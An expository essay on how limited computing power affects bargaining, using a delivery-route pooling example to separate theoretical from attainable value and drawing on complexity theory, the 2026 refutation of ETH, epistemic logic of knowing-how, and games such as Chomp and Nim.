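# Bargaining over problems that are hard to solve: what a proposal is worth to an agent with limited computing power

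## The problem and the terms it needs

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties who could gain from an agreement settle on its terms. Its standard models assume that the parties know the total value of an agreement and bargain over how to divide it. In many real negotiations, nobody knows that value. Two firms might gain by pooling their vehicles, or two universities by sharing their laboratory equipment, but how much they would gain depends on a plan that somebody has to compute, and the computation can take far longer than the negotiation.

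Two delivery companies serve the same region. Working alone, company A earns 40 a week and company B earns 30, in thousands of euros. If they pooled their parcels and trucks, one of A's trucks could serve a customer of B's that it already passes, and the best joint route plan would earn 120. But finding the best plan is intractable, meaning that no method the companies have will reliably find it in the time available. A has software that usually finds decent plans. By the deadline, it will produce a joint plan worth either 110 or 60, with equal probability. What value should the companies bargain over?

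The figures are illustrative, but the setting comes from *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002). In the paper, dispatch centres know all of the next week's deliveries by Friday evening and need finished routes by Monday morning, when the trucks leave. Every parcel must be delivered, no truck may exceed its limits on weight, volume and distance, and each truck must return to one of its own centre's depots. Each centre's own routing problem and the joint problem are both hard.

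A company can know the figure of 120 without having the plan that earns it, because a proof can establish how good the best solution is without producing one. Suppose for now that both companies know the figure.

### What there is to bargain over

In economics, a party's *fallback* is what it gets if the talks fail. A's fallback is 40 and B's is 30. The *surplus* of a joint plan is its value minus the sum of the fallbacks. The best joint plan is worth 120, so its surplus is 120 − 70 = 50. Larson and Sandholm call a situation "bargaining" if the parties can reach an agreement that benefits both, they disagree about which agreement to make, and nobody can impose one on a party that refuses.

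The delivery companies may not meet the first condition. If A's software returns the plan worth 60, the surplus is −10 and the companies do better working separately. The *best* joint plan is worth at least 70, since keeping both old sets of routes counts as a joint plan, but A's software may find a worse one. On Saturday, while the computers are still running, the companies do not know whether there is a surplus to divide.

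Suppose, though, that both already had the plan worth 120. How they divide the money depends on the rules of the negotiation. Under a *take-it-or-leave-it offer*, one side names a payment and the other can only accept or refuse. If A makes the offer, B should accept anything above 30, so A offers 30 or slightly more and keeps about 90. If B makes the offer, A gets 40 and B keeps 80. Whoever makes the offer gets the whole surplus. This rule is extreme, but it matters here because the bargaining between Larson and Sandholm's dispatch centres reduces to a single offer of this kind, made at the deadline.

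A more balanced answer is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If A receives $x$ and B receives $y$, the companies maximise

$$(x-40)(y-30) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y=120.$$

If A gains $g$, B gains $50-g$, and the product $g(50-g)$ is largest at $g=25$. A then receives 65 and B receives 55. This even split of the gains gives a product of 625, while giving 35 to A and 15 to B gives 525. Nash justified the product rule by showing that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the parties leave no gain unused, parties in identical positions gain equally, the units in which a party measures its utility do not affect the outcome, and removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change it.

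When money can pass freely between the parties and each values every extra euro equally, the Nash solution is an even split of the surplus. The split is uneven if, for example, one party is much more averse to risk than the other. The even split is enough to analyze the delivery companies' case.

Both rules need a total to divide. If that total is 120, the value of the best plan, each company gains 25 and B's share is 55. But suppose A promises B 55 and then has to run whatever plan its software finds. A keeps 55 if the plan is worth 110 and 5 if it is worth 60. That averages 30, which is less than A earns alone, so dividing the best plan's value fairly can leave one side worse off than no deal.

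### Why a plan can be easy to check and hard to find

The word *problem* has a technical sense here. Planning delivery routes in general is a problem; next week's particular parcels, trucks and distances make up one *instance* of it. Harsha and Charikar (2009), in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms*, give the standard definition. An optimisation problem has a set of possible instances $x$ and a set of candidate solutions $y$. A feasibility function, $\text{feas}(x,y)$, equals 1 if $y$ respects the constraints and 0 if it does not, and a second function, $\text{value}(x,y)$, gives the worth of the solution. The optimal value of an instance is

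$$\text{OPT}(x)=\max\{\text{value}(x,y) : \text{feas}(x,y)=1\}.$$

For the companies, $x$ is next week's deliveries, $y$ is a route plan and $\text{OPT}(x)$ is 120.

Checking a given plan is much easier than finding the best one. To check a plan, an agent works out $\text{value}(x,y)$ by adding up distances and costs, and tests $\text{feas}(x,y)$ by comparing each truck's load with its limit. This takes about a minute with a spreadsheet. The "max" in the formula is hard to compute because it ranges over every possible plan. One truck with 20 stops can visit them in $20!$ orders, about 2.4 billion billion. A computer that tested a billion orders a second would need 77 years to test them all.

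Better methods exist. Finding the shortest round trip through $n$ points is called the *travelling salesman problem*, the classic simplified version of routing. The same lecture notes record that a technique called dynamic programming solves it in roughly $n^2 2^n$ steps. This greatly raises the number of stops a computer can handle, but there is still a limit. A trip with 20 stops takes about 400 million steps, less than a second on the same computer, while one with 60 stops would take about 130,000 years.

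Computer scientists consider the growth in a method's work manageable only if the method runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the instance, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Doubling the size of the instance then multiplies the work by a fixed factor, whereas a method that takes $2^n$ steps needs twice as many for each stop added.

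*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a joint plan worth at least 110?" is in NP because a plan worth that much is the evidence. A question in NP is *NP-complete* if every other question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for all of them. Strictly, only the yes-or-no version of the routing problem is NP-complete, but finding the best plan is at least as hard.

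A plan worth 120 proves that the companies can earn 120, but not that they can't earn 121. Nobody knows a form of short, checkable evidence that would prove, for every instance, that no better plan exists. So even if A's software found the best plan on Saturday night, A might have no way to tell that it was the best.

A uses a *heuristic*, a method that often finds good solutions but does not guarantee the best one. A typical heuristic for routing starts with any legal route, swaps two stops at random, keeps the change if it improves the route, and repeats until time runs out. Because the swaps are random, running the same software on the same deliveries for a weekend can produce a very good plan or a poor one.

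### How hardness claims stand in December 2026

A claim that a problem is intractable nearly always depends on an unproven assumption. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack polynomial-time methods. Whether such methods exist is the open P versus NP question, where P is the set of problems that some method solves in polynomial time. One informal version, from Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies*, is whether trying an exponential number of possibilities one by one is ever essentially the best anyone can do. Researchers who wanted a sharper statement than "not polynomial" relied on a stronger conjecture until it was disproved in October 2026.

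An instance of 3-SAT, the prototype of the NP-complete problems, is a list of clauses, each of a form such as "this variable is true, or that one is false, or that third one is true". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the $n$ variables satisfies every clause. Exhaustive search tries up to $2^n$ settings. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a branching method from 1985 that needs only about $1.618^n$ steps, which is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that there is a limit to such improvements. Their *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) holds that there is a constant $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

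OpenAI announced an algorithm that breaks through every such floor, with a proof in the computer-checked language Lean. Within days came Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also formalised in Lean, whose core an internal research model had found on 16 October with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch. The running time is, up to less important factors, 2 raised to a constant times

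$$\frac{n\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

As $n$ grows, this exponent shrinks as a fraction of $n$, so no fixed $c$ satisfies the hypothesis. SETH, a stronger variant of the hypothesis, is therefore also false. Simpler proofs soon followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. P versus NP remains open, because although ETH would have implied that P and NP differ, its failure does not imply that they are the same.

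None of this helps with a practical problem such as routing trucks, because the fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ goes to zero extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 at $n=2^{16}$, which is 65,536 variables, and is still one half at $n=2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. The fraction is also multiplied by a large constant.

Two papers estimate how large an input must be before these algorithms could help. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameter choices that the better of its two algorithms amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the size at which Anthropic's proved bound starts to beat the best earlier methods. For counting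 solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, that size was about $2^{33858}$ clauses, which Majdoddin's improvements lowered to about $2^{420}$. For general 3-SAT, the improved estimate is $2^{8.6\cdot 10^9}$ variables. Majdoddin also proved that, for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's, no choice of constants gives a gain on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. OpenAI's algorithm lies outside that class, and a new idea might avoid both limits. The published algorithms are useless in practice and were not meant to be run.

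Another difficulty, unrelated to constants, is that the new algorithms solve 3-SAT, so the companies would first have to translate their routes into it. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that this translation creates too many variables for the result to improve on the best exact methods for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly $2^n$ steps. A tour has to record which stop comes in which position. Using one variable for each pairing of a stop with a position takes $n^2$ variables, and an algorithm slightly faster than $2^{n^2}$ is far slower than $2^n$. Writing the positions as binary numbers reduces the count to about $n\log n$, but substituting that into the exponent above still gives more than $n$.

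*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for network problems whose solution must form one connected piece. The speed-up carries over to problems that impose only local conditions, such as choosing a small set of points that touches every link in a network. But connectedness is a condition on the whole solution, and the natural way to encode it again takes about $n\log n$ variables.

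Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to a weaker conjecture, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It holds that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The October algorithms do not refute it, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of $L$. Brunner and colleagues show that a great many results that used to rest on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. For the travelling salesman problem in the plane, for example, ETH had ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of $n^{0.49}$ or $n^{0.499}$.

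That is only partly reassuring, because the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved. ETH stood for 27 years before it was refuted, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is refuted too.

Hardness in this sense also describes the worst case, and next week's deliveries are probably easier than that. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, including the travelling salesman problem. He concludes that a proof of NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

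Hardness conjectures matter little to the companies. Their problem requires only that A, with its own software and computers, cannot count on finding the best plan for this one instance by Monday morning. A could be in that position even if P equaled NP, since a polynomial-time method can still be far too slow. Even if every hardness conjecture were true, A might be able to count on finding the best plan for a particular week's deliveries.

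### Theoretical value and attainable value

Two quantities need separate names. The *theoretical value* of a proposal is what it yields if somebody solves its underlying problem optimally. For the pooling proposal it is $\text{OPT}(x)=120$. The *attainable value* is what a given agent can expect from the proposal with the methods, time and computing power it has. If A commits itself to running whatever plan its heuristic returns, the attainable value is

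$$\tfrac12\cdot 110+\tfrac12\cdot 60=85.$$

The surplus shrinks from 50 to 15. (The right to drop a bad plan and go back to separate routes would be worth something extra.)

The 120 depends only on the instance, while the 85 also depends on A's software, A's machines and the length of the weekend. If A rents faster computers, the 85 may rise but the 120 won't change. If B has a better heuristic, the same proposal may have an attainable value of 105 for B. The two companies can then disagree about what pooling is worth even though they agree about every customer, truck and distance.

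A and B already have the order book, the map and the price list, which together completely determine the best plan. They lack the result of a calculation on that information. This differs from ordinary business risk, in which a company is missing a fact about the world, such as next week's fuel price.

Classical decision theory and game theory do not allow for that kind of ignorance, because they assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent, if it knows the deliveries, also knows the best plan immediately and without any computation. It would never run a heuristic, and the attainable value of any proposal would equal the theoretical value. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, counts logical omniscience and economic rationality among the topics on which the study of computing resources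 offers philosophers new insights. The idealisation matters more when several agents interact. A limited reasoner may have good reason to abandon a strategy that is best for a perfect reasoner, and Larson and Sandholm point out that an equilibrium among fully rational agents does not in general remain an equilibrium once their computation is limited.

The classical theory can handle this case if an economist treats "run the heuristic until Monday" as an action with uncertain consequences, like buying a lottery ticket that pays 110 or 60. Standard expected-value reasoning then gives the 85, and most formal models of limited computation do something similar. But the economist has then written the agent's limits into the description of the problem by hand and supplied the odds. A real company has to estimate the odds itself, usually from how the software did on other weeks' deliveries. It also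 has to decide how much of the weekend to spend improving that estimate and how much to spend improving the plan, a decision that an agent with unlimited reasoning power never faces.

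## Knowing that a result can be had and knowing how to get it

Company A knows that some joint plan earns 120, but it doesn't have such a plan. "A knows that it can earn 120" is easy to confuse with "A knows how to earn 120", and a negotiator who confuses them may promise B 55 out of money that is never earned.

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, gives the two statements different forms. In the account that Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962, an agent knows something if it has ruled out every possibility in which that thing is false. Logicians write $K\varphi$ for "the agent knows that $\varphi$". Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, surveys how logicians have extended this account to knowing who, knowing what and knowing how. Most of the extensions turn on the order of two symbols. Let $\varphi(x)$ mean that $x$ is a way to reach the goal, and compare

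$$K\,\exists x\,\varphi(x)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \exists x\,K\varphi(x).$$

The formula on the left means "I know that some $x$ works", and the one on the right means "there is an $x$ that I know works". A detective who finds a body with a knife in its back knows that somebody is the murderer. The right-hand formula applies only when the detective has identified a particular person.

Philosophers call the left-hand reading *de dicto* and the right-hand one *de re*. In the *de dicto* reading, something works in every possibility that the agent has not ruled out, but it may be a different thing in each. The *de re* reading requires the same thing to work in all of them, so *de re* knowledge implies *de dicto* knowledge but not the reverse (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017, *Strategically Knowing How*).

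The phrase "the best joint plan" picks out a single plan (if there are no ties), and A knows that this plan earns 120, but A can't carry out a plan it knows only by that description. Hintikka dealt with the same problem in answers to questions. If someone asks who gave the first speech, "the first speaker" is a true but useless answer, so Hintikka required the questioner also to know who the named person is. Wang notes that philosophers can dispute whether this requirement applies in every context. It clearly applies to a delivery company like A, which needs a plan its drivers can follow.

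### The traveller at the fork

Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, separate the two kinds of knowledge with an example. A traveller $a$ comes to a fork in the road. A sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but it does not say which is which. Three operators describe the traveller's position, with $p$ standing for prosperity:

- $S_a p$: the traveller has a strategy that leads to $p$;
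- $K_a S_a p$: the traveller knows that such a strategy exists;
- $H_a p$: the traveller knows how to reach $p$.

The model has two possible starting states. In state $u$ the left road leads to prosperity, and in state $v$ the right road does. The traveller cannot tell $u$ from $v$. Each state has a successful strategy ("left" in $u$, "right" in $v$), so $S_a p$ is true in both, and therefore so is $K_a S_a p$. But $H_a p$ requires a single choice that succeeds in all the states the traveller cannot tell apart. Neither choice succeeds in both $u$ and $v$, so $H_a p$ is false.

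In a second version of the map, the left road leads to prosperity in both states. The traveller still cannot tell which state is real but knows how to prosper, by going left. Not knowing a fact prevents someone from knowing how to get a result only if the right choice depends on that fact.

An agent can also have a winning strategy without knowing that it has one. In another of their examples, two agents vote on which road to take, and they take the default road unless both vote against it. In state $u$ the default leads to prosperity, so either agent can secure it alone by voting for the default. In state $v$ the default leads to death, and one vote cannot prevent it. An agent who cannot tell $u$ from $v$ has a winning vote in $u$ but does not know that it has one or which vote it is. If the other agent can tell the states apart, it knows how to prosper in $u$.

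Knowing how to get a result can mean having a plan that depends on what the agent learns along the way. Fervari and colleagues describe a doctor whose patient is in pain and may have an allergy. Without the allergy, pills cure the pain and surgery is not an option. With the allergy, pills may fail and surgery is certain to work, so neither treatment is sure to work in both cases. If the doctor can test for the allergy, then testing first and choosing pills or surgery based on the result works in both cases, so the doctor knows how to cure the pain. If there is no test, the doctor knows that a cure exists but not how to achieve it.

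Two principles from these logics matter for what follows. In Naumov and Tao's system, an agent that does not know how to reach $p$ knows that it does not ($\neg H_a p \to K_a \neg H_a p$). In the system of Fervari and colleagues, an agent that knows how to get into a position where it would know how to reach $p$ already knows how to reach $p$. The doctor with a test is an example of the second principle.

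### When no fact is missing

In all these cases, the agent lacks a fact about the world, such as which road is safe or whether the patient has the allergy. A better sign or a test result would supply it. The delivery companies lack only the result of a calculation. Naumov and Tao allow a group to pool what its members know, but pooling would not give the companies the plan.

Board games show the difficulty clearly because both players see everything. *The fundamental theorem of finite games* (Hamkins, 2025) explains that in every finite two-player game with no hidden information and no chance, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Chess is such a game, so perfect strategies for it exist, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they lead to a win or a draw, or what the moves are.

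But a chess player in Naumov and Tao's logic could not be in the traveller's position, because only one state fits what the player sees. A choice that works in every state the player cannot tell apart from the current one is then just a choice that works in the current state, so $S_a p$ and $H_a p$ coincide. In this logic, if White has a forced win, White knows how to force it. This is logical omniscience again, since the rules of chess settle which moves win, and Hintikka's agent has ruled out everything that contradicts them.

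The principle about getting into a position to know leads to the same conclusion. Anyone with enough paper and time can work through every line of play in a finite game, and the work is sure to end. If computing counts as an action, like the doctor's test, then every player knows how to find out how to play perfectly, and so knows how to play perfectly. Fervari and colleagues require that a strategy always finish after finitely many steps, but they don't limit the number of steps.

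Naumov and Tao's model does include a limit on the agent's memory, but none on its computing. A traveller who reached the fork by a route that reveals which state is the real one, and who then forgets the route, knows only that a safe road exists. The two formulas survive the objection, since "A knows that some plan works, and there is no plan that A knows works" describes A exactly. The objection counts against the account of $K$, under which A could never be in that condition.

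### Chomp: a winning move that nobody can name

The game of Chomp, which David Gale introduced in 1974, is a very pure example of this structure. The board is a rectangular bar of chocolate whose top-left square is poisonous. Players take turns choosing a remaining square and eating it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever eats the poisonous square loses.

The first player can always win on any board larger than a single square. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives the standard proof, a type of argument that began with John Nash's analysis of the game Hex. Suppose the first player eats only the bottom-right corner square. If that wins, a winning first move exists. Otherwise, the second player has a winning reply. But every possible bite includes the bottom-right corner, so the reply leaves the same board as if the first player had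 opened with that bite. The first player could therefore have won by opening with it.

The proof takes a few lines and covers boards of every size, but it doesn't identify a winning move or even show whether taking only the corner square wins. Bodwin and Grossman show that, for a broader class of games that includes Chomp, there is probably no efficient method for finding a winning move, even though the same argument proves that a winning move exists.

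Explicit strategies exist for some boards. In *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp*, Garg (2026) shows that the first player can win on a two-row board by always leaving the top row exactly one square longer than the bottom row. The first player begins by eating the last square of the bottom row. If the opponent then shortens the bottom row to $c$ squares, the first player cuts the top row to $c+1$. If the opponent cuts the top row to $b$ squares, both rows now have $b$, and the first player takes one more from the bottom. Eventually the opponent is left with only the poisonous square.

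On a square board, the first player eats the square diagonally next to the poison. This leaves the top row and the left-hand column, two arms of equal length that meet at the poison. The first player then matches each of the opponent's moves by taking the same number of squares from the other arm. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, proved that this opening wins on square boards and no others. On any other board it leaves arms of unequal length, and the opponent wins by making them equal.

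With three rows there is no simple formula of this kind. *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* (Sheiner, 2026) proved that every board with three rows and $n$ columns has exactly one winning first move, settling the three-row case of a question Gale had asked 52 years earlier. The move is never in the top row. For example, it is in the second row if $n$ is 3, 4, 6 or 8, and in the third if $n$ is 2, 5, 7 or 9. Finding its row and column for a given board requires a recurrence, a calculation that builds up the answer from smaller boards. A player can therefore have detailed *de dicto* knowledge, that there is exactly one winning move and that it is not in the top row, and still not know which move to make.

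Garg tabulated all 961,619,972 losing positions for four rows and up to 3,000 columns in about 70 minutes on a laptop. Padhi writes that computation is "the only known access" to a winning move for boards in general. The winning first moves look irregular. The $8\times10$ board has two, and Padhi found that the $10\times42$ board has three: row 5, column 36; row 7, column 30; and row 8, column 26. The $10\times42$ board has about 15.8 billion possible positions, and this number grows exponentially as a board gains both rows and columns.

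### Nim: one rule for every position

Gale called Chomp "a curious Nim-type game". In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Here too, both players can see everything, and the number of positions grows very fast with the number of heaps. But in 1901 Charles Bouton published a complete theory of Nim that fits in a paragraph.

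To find a winning move in Nim, a player can write the size of each heap in binary, one under the other, and count the 1s in each column. The player to move can win if at least one column has an odd number of 1s, and any move that makes every column even is a winning move. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. The left and right columns each contain two 1s, but the middle column contains only one. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 changes 011 to 001, which makes every column even.

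The proof is also short. A move changes only one heap, so if every column is even, any move makes at least one column odd. If some column is odd, the player can choose a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flip that heap's digit in every odd column, which makes every column even. The leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. A player who always leaves every column even therefore never faces an empty table, because an empty table has every column even. The proof works for any number of heaps of any size.

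A logically omniscient player would find Nim and Chomp equally easy. What other people know about Nim obviously differs from what they know about Chomp, and an account of knowledge should capture that difference.

### Knowledge as a fast procedure

In the essay cited in the previous section, Aaronson proposes tying knowledge to efficient computation, and begins with prime numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was $p = 2^{43112609}-1$. The first prime larger than $p$ is also a specific number, and a program could eventually print it, but it didn't count as a known prime. Aaronson's explanation is that mathematicians have a method for writing out the digits of $2^k-1$ in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but have no comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime.

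This makes Hintikka's extra requirement more precise. An agent given a description such as "the next prime" or "the best joint plan" can identify the number or plan described only if it has a fast way to work it out from the description.

Another of Aaronson's examples comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that $43\times37=1591$, perhaps by noticing that it equals $40^2-3^2$, but far fewer can name the prime factors of 1591. The two answers contain the same information, which raises the question of whether someone who can give only the first knows the factors. Aaronson suggests that this question is badly posed as long as it concerns a single fact, because knowing the answer to a question means having a fast procedure for an unlimited family of similar questions. A person can have a fast procedure for multiplying and none for factoring, so there is no contradiction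 in knowing the first answer but not the second.

On this proposal a player can know how to win at Nim but not at Chomp, even though no fact about either game is hidden. Nor does an agent become omniscient by combining functions it can compute quickly and then combining the results. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed rules for building efficiently computable functions out of simpler ones. Applying the rules without limit yields exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, so an agent that has every consequence of its know-how still can't compute most functions.

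Aaronson raises three objections to the proposal, one of which is that an agent who already has every polynomial-time function seems to have no algorithms left to learn. He replies that an agent may have a procedure without knowing what it computes, but admits that this calls for a further theory of how agents know about algorithms.

Every question also belongs to many families of questions. It takes work to tell whether an arbitrary six-digit number is composite, meaning that it is a product of two smaller numbers, but 432,150 is easy because it ends in 0. So the agent needs a fast procedure for some family and must also notice that the question belongs to it. In Chomp, likewise, finding a winning first move on an arbitrary large board is hopeless, but it is easy on a $500\times500$ board for a player who notices that the board is square.

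The most serious objection concerns games of fixed size. Playing chess perfectly on the ordinary board would take perhaps $10^{60}$ steps. Because that number is a constant, a theory about how work grows with size cannot explain why a player who knows the rules does not also know the perfect strategy. Aaronson answers that enormous constants are rare enough in practice that we can accept growth rates as explanations until somebody shows otherwise. The impractical 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 show that this presumption can fail.

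For an agent with a deadline, a simple fix is to count actual steps instead of growth rates, so that A knows how to do whatever it can compute by Monday morning. But this definition is less tidy than Cobham's rules, because an agent may have time over a weekend for either of two calculations but not both, and so could know how to do each one without knowing how to do both. Aaronson concedes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the general problem, and offers his proposal as a solution for a limiting case, in which the questions grow without bound.

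### Solved games and three grades of knowledge

Victor Allis's 1994 thesis set out the standard terms for how fully a game has been solved. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if researchers have proved what result perfect play gives from the starting position. It is *weakly solved* if they also have a strategy that achieves this result from the start, and *strongly solved* if they have one for every legal position. For weak and strong solutions, Allis required the strategy to run on reasonable resources. Without this requirement, exhaustive search would strongly solve every finite game.

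Chomp in general is ultra-weakly solved. The mirroring strategy weakly solves square boards, since it wins from the start but doesn't help someone who takes over halfway through an irregular game. The rule for two rows and Bouton's rule for Nim are strong solutions.

These labels record how much of a game a solution covers, but not whether the solution is a rule or a giant list of answers. That difference matters for bargaining because the companies will face a new instance next week. A different division is more useful here. An agent *knows the value* if it knows what the best plan or best play yields. It *holds a solution* if it has a plan or strategy it can carry out to achieve this value. It *understands a method* if it can solve new cases of the same kind.

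Anyone who has followed the strategy-stealing proof knows the value of Chomp on a $10\times42$ board, which is a win for the first player. A solution must include more than the three winning openings, because the player will need another move after the opponent replies. A full solution could be a table with one bit for each position, marking it won or lost, which would take about 2 gigabytes. A phone could store this table and use it to play perfectly, but the table would not show how to play on an $11\times43$ board.

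An agent can also understand a method without having the solution. Someone who knows the three-row recurrence but has not run it for a board with a million columns needs only computing time to find the winning move.

### Queen against rook

A chess endgame table gives the result and a best move for every position with a particular set of pieces, so it is a strong solution of that ending. To build one, a program lists all the positions, marks the checkmates, and works backwards from them. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Tables now cover all positions with seven pieces or fewer.

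Chess players knew long before computers that king and queen normally beat king and rook. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed the table for this ending and had a machine use it to defend the rook's side. The grandmaster Walter Browne, several times champion of the United States, played the queen's side. By the usual account, his starting position was a win in about 30 moves according to the table, but he failed to win within 50, the point at which the defender can claim a draw. The machine kept moving its rook away from its king, which textbooks treated as a mistake. Browne studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

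Before the first game, Browne knew the value of the position and thought he also had the method. He lacked the know-how and didn't know that he lacked it, which Naumov and Tao's principle rules out. The principle is false for limited agents. Like Browne, a company that has never tested its software on a hard week may lack the know-how without knowing it.

The machine held a complete solution to the ending. We can't tell from two games whether Browne had come to understand the ending by learning a general method or had memorised some manoeuvres. If he had learned a method, it was inefficient, since he needed about 20 more moves than perfect play would have taken. A person who understands a method can perform worse on a given instance than a device that looks up the answer.

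Aaronson discusses an extreme version of such a table, a list of every possible conversation with a suitable reply to each. In principle, the list would let a computer pass as human, though it would not fit in the observable universe. Some philosophers argue that a compact, fast program that did the same would need internal structure, such as representations of abstract concepts, and that this would make it a candidate for real understanding. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but declines to endorse it as a theory of minds. For games, it suggests a rough test of whether a method is both compact and fast. "Search every line of play" is a short instruction, but it takes far too long to carry out. Looking up a move in an endgame table is fast, but the table takes up a great deal of space. Bouton's rule is both short and fast, as one would expect of a method that carries over to new cases.

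### Understanding why a method works

Someone can apply a short, fast rule like Bouton's by rote without understanding why it works. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is true involves being able to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the relevant facts differ. Knowing that it is true, or even being told why, does not guarantee any of these abilities.

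The difference shows when the rules of Nim are changed so that whoever takes the last counter loses. The rote player carries on as before and loses, but a player who knows why the even-column rule works can repair it. Unless every heap starts with a single counter, at some turn exactly one heap will have more than one. Some column is then odd, so the player to move is the one who has been leaving even columns. That player can cut the large heap to one counter or to none, whichever leaves an odd number of single counters, and the opponent will have to take the last of them. Similarly, a Chomp player who sees that mirroring depends on equal arms can tell without trying it that it will fail on a $10\times42$ board.

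An agent can even be sure that a solution is right without being able to produce one. Padhi reports that Anthropic's model Claude supplied the mathematical ideas, the proofs and the code, while Padhi chose the problems, ran the computations and insisted on checking results against values known from other sources. Padhi had taken one university course in multivariable calculus and writes that neither would have obtained the results alone. Similarly, B could check a joint plan that A's software had found and run its trucks according to it, but be no better able to plan the following week.

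### Is know-how a kind of knowing-that?

The formula $\exists x\,K\varphi(x)$ treats know-how as knowledge that a particular method works. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), denied that know-how is knowledge of facts. His best-known argument is a regress. If doing something intelligently always required first considering a fact about how to do it, nobody could get started, because considering a fact can also be done intelligently or stupidly, and so would require first considering a further fact.

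Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that people use what they know without first considering it, as when they turn a doorknob to open a door. As Wang summarises their view, knowing how to do something means knowing that a particular way is a way to do it, and grasping that way in a "practical mode of presentation". The last condition excludes someone who watches a cyclist, correctly thinks "that is a way to ride a bicycle", and falls off when they try it. Critics such as John Koethe answered that grasping a way practically seems to be the same thing as know-how, in which case the definition still relies on Ryle's distinction.

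How much this matters depends on the task. A driver who can read a written route plan needs no special mode of presentation to follow it, so the formula captures nearly everything of interest in that case. Browne, however, could not have used the table at the board if someone had given it to him as a list of facts. He spent weeks studying it, trying to turn it into something he could use.

Know-how also differs from ability. Wang notes that people can digest food without knowing how to, and that a pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play. Wang therefore makes know-how conditional. $Kh(\psi,\varphi)$ means the agent knows how to achieve $\varphi$ when $\psi$ holds, as a chef knows how to cook a dish given the ingredients and a kitchen. For the delivery companies, the condition includes having the computers and the weekend available. If A's machines fail on Saturday, its planners know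 as much about routing as they did on Friday, but the attainable value of pooling has fallen.

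## Problems whose value is easier to find than their solution

The delivery companies know that the best joint plan earns 120, but they do not have the plan. Suppose a consultant could instantly and correctly tell them the value of the best solution to any planning problem they describe, but never supplied a plan. The companies could still find the plan by asking about one altered version of their problem after another.

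A small logic formula shows how this works. It has three variables, each true or false, and four clauses, in which $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not":

$$(x\lor y\lor z)\qquad(\lnot x\lor y)\qquad(\lnot y\lor z)\qquad(\lnot x\lor\lnot z)$$

The task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, a problem known as Max-3-SAT. The agent asks only for values:

1. How many clauses can the best setting satisfy? Four.
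2. How many if $x$ is true? Three, so $x$ has to be false.
3. How many if $x$ is false and $y$ is true? Four, so $y$ can be true.
4. How many if $x$ is false, $y$ is true and $z$ is true? Four.

The agent now has a setting that satisfies every clause, although each answer was only a number. With $n$ variables, it asks $n+1$ questions instead of searching through $2^n$ settings. Computer scientists call this a *search-to-decision reduction* because it reduces finding a solution to deciding what values are possible. Golovnev, Guo and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *On the (im)possibility of branch-and-bound search-to-decision reductions* that finding a best setting therefore takes at most about $n$ times as long as answering one such question.

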